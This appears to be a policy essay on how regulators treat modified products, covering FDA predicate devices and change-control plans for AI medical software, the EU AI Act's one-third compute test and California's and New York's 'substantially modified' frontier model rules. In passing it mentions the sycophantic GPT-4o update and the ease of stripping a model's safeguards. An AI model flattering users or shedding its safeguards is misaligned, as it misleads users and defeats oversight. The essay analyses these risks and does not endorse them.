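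Fully reviewing every device would require far more staff. Congress heard in 1987 that a full review took 1,200 hours. At that rate, 3,000 applications a year would take 3.6 million hours, or the work of about 2,000 full-time reviewers. At 20 hours per 510(k) review, 33 reviewers could handle the same number. Both figures are old, and 510(k) reviews have since become more demanding, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures changed considerably. Under full review, patients would also wait for better batteries and corrected software. Meanwhile, the oldest products would face no new competition, which is what Congress was trying to avoid.

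Full approval doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, told UCSF (2013) that even devices with premarket approval haven't always been through randomised trials, and wanted high-risk devices to have both the approval and the trials. That argument is strong for an artificial hip but weak for a thermometer, and much of the dispute is about which devices belong in which class.

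*Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Robles, 2026) proposes using software to estimate from an application how likely the device is to be recalled, and sending the doubtful cases to human experts for closer review. The findings on recalled predicates suggest that applications contain some information useful for predicting recalls, although a manufacturer who knew which information the software used could choose a predicate that lowered the estimate.

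### Choosing a better predicate

The FDA has tried to get manufacturers to compare new devices with better predicates. In 2018 it considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers towards newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after public comments. An old implant may have decades of reassuring results, while a recent software predicate is more likely to have modern security.

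The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) asks manufacturers to consider the record of the predicate, the older device used for comparison. They should prefer one that was cleared using well-established test methods, still performs as expected, has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and has never been recalled over its design. For example, if reports show that a pump's battery often fails and injures people, the manufacturer should choose a different pump or, if there is no other, explain how the new device deals with the fault. The FDA would also like the public summary of each clearance to describe how the company chose its predicate.

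These are recommendations, and a voluntarily recalled device is still a lawful predicate. They directly address the problem Kadakia and colleagues measured. They do much less about creep, because model 9 in the example above could satisfy all four and still be very different from model 1.

The draft has also moved slowly. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "Under Construction" list, which ranks below the agency's two priority lists and covers documents it intends to develop as resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

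## Can a regulator approve future changes before they are made?

Requiring a new clearance for each significant change works poorly for software that learns from data. The maker may want to retrain the software every few months as new patient records come in, and any retraining could significantly affect how well it works.

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes two options for a regulator. It can authorise only the version that the company submitted, a "locked" algorithm that stays the same until the next review and so gets no benefit from new data. Or it can authorise an algorithm that keeps adapting after the review, which may soon differ from what the regulator examined. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the American market as locked.

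Babic and colleagues think this choice misses the main risks, some of which arise even if nobody changes the algorithm. The patients may change, as when a children's ward uses software trained on adults. A new treatment may change the link between a symptom and its outcome. A model may also be unstable, giving very different answers for two nearly identical patients. Babic and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring how a system performs where people use it.

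### The plan and its legal basis

In April 2019 the FDA proposed a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, under which it authorises a device together with a list of future changes and the tests for them. The agency accepted some plans before any statute mentioned them. An early one, in February 2020, was for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart.

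In December 2022, Congress gave the plans a statutory basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would normally need a new submission does not need one if it is consistent with an authorised plan. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the section applies to every type of device and that plans are optional.

FDA's detailed advice for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency issued that December and reissued in August 2025. The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group (2025) in *RA/QA News Roll*. The 2025 version keeps the basic design, asking for a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device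 regulators finalised principles for such plans in August 2026, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change and the performance the company expects from it. The FDA recommends that the company include only a limited number of specific changes that it can test. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the changes will install automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.

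A single plan can cover many versions because it can allow local changes. A company could retrain its software separately for 200 hospitals and end up with 200 versions, none of which the FDA has reviewed individually. The company has to explain in advance what conditions at a hospital would justify a local version.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four matters:

- **Data:** how the company will collect new data and keep the test cases separate from the training cases.
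- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change and what will prompt a retraining, such as a shift in the patients it sees.
- **Testing:** the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks for each change.
- **Release:** how the company will install the update, tell users about it and watch for problems afterwards.

The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change compared with the original device. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and what happens if the company makes all of them.

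The monitoring requirements partly address the concern raised by Babic and colleagues, because a company that watches for changes in its patient population can retrain its model when it finds them. But plans are optional, so this helps only with devices whose makers choose to have a plan.

### An update from start to finish

The FDA's fullest example is software for intensive care. It reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The company wants to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. The company's plan requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate. The plan also requires the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

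The agency leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and gives ten false alarms per patient per week. If the plan sets a margin of three percentage points, tests must show with 95% confidence that an update detects more than 87% of emergencies.

The company collects new data as the protocol specifies, retrains the model and tests it on 1,500 emergencies held out of training. The new version detects 1,335 of them, or 89%, and false alarms fall significantly, to seven a week. With this many cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 87.4% to 90.6%. The lower end is above 87%, so the update passes. The company changes the labelling, informs users, records the change in its own files and releases the update without asking the FDA.

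If the company had tested only 300 emergencies and detected the same 89%, the lower end of the interval would have been about 85%, and the update would have failed. Applying the pass mark to the lower end of the interval, rather than to the average, gives the company a reason to collect enough evidence.

In the FDA's second version of the story, the retrained model performs no better at its original task, but the company notices that it can also predict instability before it begins. Although this ability might save lives, the company still needs a new submission before advertising it, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

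### Keeping small losses from adding up

In the intensive-care example, the company compares each update with the original device, so the minimum sensitivity stays at 87% however many updates it makes. If it compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 75% without breaking the rule. The FDA's general advice is to test each update against both the original device and the previous version.

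Section 515C also limits predicate creep. A competitor that uses the monitor as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, without any later changes made under the plan. This limit lasts only until the FDA clears an updated version through a new submission.

Harmful updates can still pass their tests by chance. If each has a 5% chance of passing and a company tries 20, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming independent results. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* treats this as a problem of repeated statistical testing. In its simulations, accuracy regularly declined under simple approval rules. Rules that limited the total number of mistaken approvals prevented this and still let through most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source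 of data stayed the same, which is the assumption Babic and colleagues most distrust.

### Which changes qualify

A change must maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and keep its intended use. The FDA gives three types that may qualify: improvements in measured performance, new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, and some changes in use, such as tuning the device for a subgroup of its existing patients. The table shows how the agency applies these limits in four of its hypothetical examples.

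| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at the hospitals concerned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
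| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Working faster without falling below set levels of accuracy | Use on a new group of patients, or with a different dose of the imaging drug |

The X-ray example is the most useful for thinking about AI models. The company retrains on the same database of images, and the new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a fresh review because it looks for a different condition. The FDA's examples depend on what the device is for and how well it performs. They don't use the amount of computing or the number of altered weights as a test, and neither would reveal the change in purpose.

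### Failed tests and departures from the plan

A company whose update misses a pass mark must record the failure and not implement the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the testing equipment. It may also drop a planned change or send the FDA an ordinary submission for it.

Releasing a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or one made by a method other than the plan's, is more serious. The device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that nobody may sell, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers writing about the reissued guidance, also stress that a plan covers only the changes it specifies. The ventilator company in the table had permission for its retraining but changed the reference standard (what counts as a correct answer),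 so it had to go back to the agency.

A company that wants to change the plan itself usually needs a new submission too. If the FDA and the company can't agree on a plan, the agency can authorise the device without one.

The company has to do all this work before it knows whether it will want the changes. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises manufacturers, doubted in 2024 that the effort would always lead to faster updates. It also worried that the FDA would give companies inconsistent advice, since the agency prefers to discuss difficult plans individually.

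The market is large enough for such plans to matter. The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year, according to PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a vendor's press release. Plans are optional, so the total doesn't indicate how many devices have one. In 2024, the FDA reported that most of the submissions with plans it had seen were for machine-learning devices. It recommends that companies describe each plan in the device's public summary, which would let outsiders check what kinds of change the agency is allowing.

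### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea beyond medicine. It classes an AI system as high-risk if, for example, employers use it to choose job applicants or banks use it to judge whether someone can repay a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

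Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

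Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software's documentation provides for monthly retraining and sets limits on the error rates for men and for women. Retraining that keeps the error rates within those limits would need no new assessment. Adapting the software to recommend which employees to dismiss would need one, because that would change the software's purpose.

The EU system differs from the American one mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA's reviewers can refuse a vague plan before the product goes on sale. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Authorities can demand the documentation later, but no outside reviewer has to agree beforehand that the limits are strict enough, so a provider has some reason to describe its future changes broadly. For some products, such as many medical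 devices, the EU requires an independent body to take part in the assessment.

These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Congress gave similar treatment to devices sold before May 1976, and both exemptions give companies a reason to leave old products unchanged.

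The high-risk rules attach to a system with an intended purpose. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes.

### Devices that generate text

Generative AI devices, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions, are hard to fit into a change-control plan. These devices can accept open-ended requests, perform several tasks and respond differently to similar inputs, according to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A chatbot may have thousands of tasks, and doctors would disagree about the best answer for many of them, whereas the intensive-care monitor has one task, and doctors can establish afterwards whether a patient was unstable.

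The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed medical devices that use generative AI in November 2024. The agency asked it how to evaluate these devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards. A year later, the panel considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, along with variants for use without a prescription or by children. These variants might require very little change to the model. Under the rules for change-control plans, each would probably still need a new submission because the users or the supervision would be different.

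In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, warning that they "may introduce unique risks" (FDA, 2026). The paper doesn't set policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions for the public, on subjects including AI agents and a "competency-based" approach to evaluation before sale. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that the agency did not address whether these ideas fit within its existing legal powers.

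Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea, which is to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This is closer to what Babic and colleagues recommended in 2019. It makes sense where problems show up quickly and the company can withdraw an update, but patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime.

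RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had arrived by November, with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general "competency" and proposes that the FDA test specific tasks instead, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when someone needs urgent care. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would benefit from narrower tests, but its approach would also make change-control plans easier to write because each task could have its own pass mark.

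The Chamber also criticises the paper's proposal to rate devices on two scales: how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. If a small difference in rating led to much heavier demands, companies might design products to stay just below the threshold, much as makers of synthetic drugs designed theirs to stay outside the schedules.

Many of these devices will run on another company's base model. A device maker could put "move to the next version of the base model" in its plan, but it would be promising to test a model it had never seen and whose training it didn't control. The FDA has suggested that base model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule maker telling the agency what is in its capsules without telling the drug companies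 that use them. Submitting a file would not authorise the base model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

### Could a general-purpose model have a plan?

A developer could write a plan for updates to a general-purpose model if the plan covered specific dangers rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, the plan might require an updated model to refuse at least 98% of a secret set of requests for help with nerve agents, and to score no higher than the original model on a test of the skills needed to make them. An update that met both limits could be released immediately, and one that missed either would need a review.

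The limits would have to allow for random variation. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference in compliance with harmful requests between two models that differed only in their random seed. With differences this large, a three-point margin like the one for the intensive-care monitor would not reliably separate a real change from chance unless the developer trained several copies or repeatedly tested the exact copy it meant to release.

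A plan would also miss dangers that nobody had listed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released its GPT-4o update, so a plan written by the same people would probably have let the update through. New abilities are even harder to handle. The company with the intensive-care monitor can wait to advertise its software's ability to predict emergencies until the FDA has reviewed it, and the alarm will still work in the meantime. But a chatbot's users can ask it to do anything from the day it is released, whether or not its developer has advertised the skill. Tests for a general-purpose model would therefore have to look for dangerous abilities that the developer did not intend to add.

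## When does a modified model count as a new model in law?

Any system for approving changes needs a rule for which changes matter. The FDA asks whether a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For general-purpose AI models, regulators have looked for a test that is easier to check. The EU relies mostly on the amount of computation used to make the change. California requires a public report on each "substantially modified" model but lets large developers define that phrase.

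### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have heavier duties, such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

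Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, mentions that people may modify or fine-tune these models into new ones, but the Act has no test for when that has happened. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

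When someone modifying a model can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. If the original has systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language, images or video to be general-purpose.

A modifier who passes the threshold takes on fewer duties than the original developer had. In line with recital 109, the documentation only has to describe the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the new data. Modifiers who release their model under a free and open-source licence usually don't need the documentation. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission considers that the new model does too, so its provider must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties.

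The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible when someone else's modification falls below the threshold. It sees an exception where the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. That exception could apply often, since people who publish derivatives commonly rename them.

The compute figure is only an indicator, so a fine-tune that used little compute but greatly increased a model's systemic risk could still meet the underlying test. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, accordingly describes the question as one for case-by-case assessment. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission would find it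 awkward to fine a company that had relied on that answer, so the indicator probably works as the rule in practice. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The July 2025 test still stands. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since published further answers on how duties may vary with how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. The office expects to keep working mainly through technical discussions with companies, and to use its formal powers when those fail. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

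### Updates by the original developer

The one-third test applies only to outsiders. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model from the start of the main pre-training run as part of one model's life cycle. This includes training after release and contractors' work on the developer's behalf. The Commission reasons that developers repeatedly distil, compress and merge their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

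A developer that modifies its own model keeps its duties, because they last for the model's whole life cycle. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, which may include more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. An outsider who makes the same change may have no duties until the law treats the result as a new model, so the law needs a threshold for outsiders but not for the developer.

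Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on further training for a model that originally took 5 × 10^25. If the company made the original, the result counts as the same model and the company updates its existing paperwork. If it downloaded the original from someone else, the result counts as a new model with a new provider, even though the weights could be identical in the two cases.

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission applies the later date throughout a model's life cycle, which includes later versions built from the same pre-training run. A developer could therefore release a heavily retrained version of an older model in late 2026 and still have months to comply, while a competitor that trained an equally capable model from scratch would have to comply at once. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal,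 Vcric and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is unclear what outsiders must do if they modify one of these older models before its provider has to comply.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and a company fine-tunes it with 10^21 FLOP, or one 50,000th of the original compute. To become a provider, the company would have to use a third of the original compute, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly 17,000 times as much as it used. That is also more than the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which is meant to identify the most advanced models in the world.

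The guidelines include a formula for converting such numbers into computer time. It calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the fine-tune takes about 560 chip-hours, or three days on an eight-chip machine, and costs about $1,100 if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take 9.4 million chip-hours, or more than 130 years on the same machine, and cost about $19 million.

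The next table shows how the threshold varies with the base model and with what the modifier knows about it.

| Base model's training compute | If the modifier knows or can estimate it | If not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP (systemic risk) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A modifier who doesn't know the original figure faces a lower threshold in every row, and one 50 times lower in the second. This gives modifiers a reason to look for the figure and makes them depend on upstream developers to publish it. The fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP is well below every threshold in the table.

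The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. Training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold with less text. For some dense large language models, which use all their parameters on every token, the Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If a modifier fully fine-tunes the same model on D′ tokens, the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original training compute is 6PD′ / 6PD, or D′ / D. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how much text each party used.

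The test therefore depends on how much data the developer trained the original model on, but not on the model's size. The guidelines list one model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and another with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Someone modifying the first would pass the threshold after training it on 1.1 trillion new tokens, while someone modifying the second could use nearly 11 times as many, or 12 trillion.

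### What the draft would have caught

In April 2025 the Commission considered a much stricter rule. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed fixed compute thresholds for modifiers, of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. The company in the example would have become a provider by tripling the compute used for its fine-tune, which would have cost a little over $3,000. Under the final rule it would need to spend more than 5,000 times as much.

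The draft also covered original developers. If a developer used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to change its own model, the result would have been a "distinct model" that needed separate documentation. A smaller change would have produced only a "version". A change above 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have required a separate assessment of systemic risk. A large company's ordinary post-training could have created a distinct model several times a year. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines apply the compute threshold only to downstream actors.

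The final version dropped a useful provision from the draft. An outside modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if its training took a model from below 10^25 FLOP to above it, and it knew or should have known the original figure. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk under the Act. But the modification is only 31% of the original compute, so the modifier isn't a provider under the final indicator. The original developer had no reason to assess systemic risk, because its own model was below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, but nobody would have a clear duty to assess the modified model before its release.

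### California's "substantially modified" models

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers fewer models than the EU's rules on systemic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping pre-training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

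A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. One example of a catastrophic risk is that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon and so materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

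The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead publish a safety framework that explains how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't have to publish a definition.

An earlier California law, which Plural's *SB 53* (2025) mentions, has a more demanding definition. It requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data for each new system and each substantial modification. A substantial modification is any new version or update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through fine-tuning. The law has no compute threshold, and it also applies to people who modify other companies' systems.

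SB 53 probably doesn't apply to most downstream modifiers. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. The base model's compute probably doesn't count towards the modifier's total. If it did, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a large enough model would be a frontier developer, which would defeat the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The argument for counting it is that the law includes the original run when it classifies the model.

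### Letting companies choose the trigger

SB 53 lets companies decide whether a modified model counts as new, much as the note to file in American device law lets manufacturers judge whether their own changes need a new clearance. The device manufacturer applies a test written by the FDA, whereas the AI developer writes its own. The developer must publish its test, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework that contains the test, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks these rules.

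The voluntary policies that companies wrote before SB 53 show how much their choices can differ. OpenAI's policy of December 2023 called for new safety evaluations whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in methods) more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Only OpenAI's policy would have called for new tests of a model whose effective compute had tripled within two months.

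These policies governed when to test a model, not when to publish a report, and all three companies have since rewritten them. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its compute multiple with a judgement based on several factors, including whether an update had brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. This judgement can catch a small amount of training that has a large effect, which a compute multiple would miss, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the company decides what it expected.

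A definition based on dangerous capabilities would miss some changes that matter to users. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might count as minor, since it changed the model's manner more than its abilities. A report under SB 53 might not have helped much anyway, because the risk summaries cover only catastrophes.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the general approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and checks their claims. This is reasonable while nobody knows which changes are dangerous, and the state could compare the definitions that companies publish. But a company with a narrow definition publishes fewer reports, which gives the state less evidence that the definition is too narrow.

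By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover "substantially modified". Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the three listed definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but under the final law the department can only advise the legislature.

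### New York, Illinois and an earlier bill

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models distilled from those using more than $5 million of compute. Most rules about modification miss distilled models because distillation copies no weights.

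Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. It drops the $100 million cost test, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it now covers the same models as California's law. Developers must publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

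Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. Singer and colleagues describe it and New York's law as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that states still disagreed on key definitions and on who the rules should cover.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a threshold for when a fine-tuned model counted as new. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below either figure, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care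 that it didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no equivalent of either rule.

The table compares how much compute an outside modifier must use before each rule treats it as the developer or provider of a new model. The figure for the state laws uses the reading of "frontier developer" that excludes the base model's compute.

| Rule | Base model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Base model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
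|---|---|---|
| EU draft of April 2025, ordinary duties | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 |
| EU draft of April 2025, systemic-risk duties | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Base model not covered | 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million |
| California SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | 10^26 | 10^26 |

The strictest and most lenient rules in the second column differ by a factor of more than 30,000. None of the numbers comes from an experiment on how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

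### The case for counting compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. The developer can get a rough figure from the chip-hours on an invoice. The AI Office wrote in its draft that compute was an imperfect proxy but the best measure for legal certainty, because benchmarks were still too immature to classify models reliably. Two laboratories testing the same fine-tune could disagree about whether its capabilities had changed significantly, as chemists disagreed about XLR-11, but they would have less reason to disagree about how long the chips had run.

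A high threshold also exempts most people who modify models. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be, while Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. Few if any of the hobbyists and small companies who make derivatives will use a third of a base model's compute, and they can tell that without hiring a lawyer.

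Endal and colleagues, who run or advise businesses that build on AI, describe a company that sold a platform of chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company had added its own prompts and a search of each customer's documents, and was unsure whether selling the product under its own brand made it the provider of a general-purpose model. It concluded that it was not, because it hadn't significantly changed the model, but it kept technical documentation anyway. A vaguer test would leave many more companies unsure of their legal status.

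The threshold may also cover more modifiers in future. The Commission calls it "primarily forward-looking" and expects modifiers to use more compute over time. If heavy reinforcement learning on other companies' open-weight models became common, some of those projects could exceed the one-third threshold.

### The case against

The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, as the experiments on fine-tuning show. Endal and colleagues make the same point about the guidelines, and the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. A university could become a provider by training a small model on a vast collection of Finnish text, without making the model any more dangerous, while the test would miss someone who removed a large model's safeguards in an afternoon.

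Modifiers can also find it hard to compare their compute with the original model's, since many upstream developers don't publish their figures. Merged models are a further problem because the Commission counts the compute used to train every set of weights that goes into them. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, although the merging itself takes almost no computation. The guidelines don't make clear whether the person who merged the models has "used" any of that compute for the modification.

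Changes can also add up, as they do along a chain of medical devices. Suppose four organisations train a model further, one after another, each using 30% of the base model's compute. The final version has had more than twice as much training as the base model, but no single organisation has used one third of the base model's compute. For the largest models this is still mostly theoretical, because each step would cost millions of dollars. But for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, each step would take about 17,000 chip-hours and cost about $34,000 at the same rental price.

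The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised a different objection, that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date and are difficult to update. It proposed instead regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as American law often does in finance and insurance. The state laws have moved partly in this direction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York now uses revenue rather than compute to decide which companies are large frontier developers. Both states still use the 10^26 threshold to decide which companies are frontier developers at all.

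The one-third test is easier to defend if the original developer has already assessed what small modifications could do. The Commission's reasoning depends on this. It makes whoever carries out a large modification responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effect of so much extra training, which implies that the provider can foresee the effect of less. In its draft, the AI Office even assumed that no downstream modification yet made a significant difference to systemic risk.

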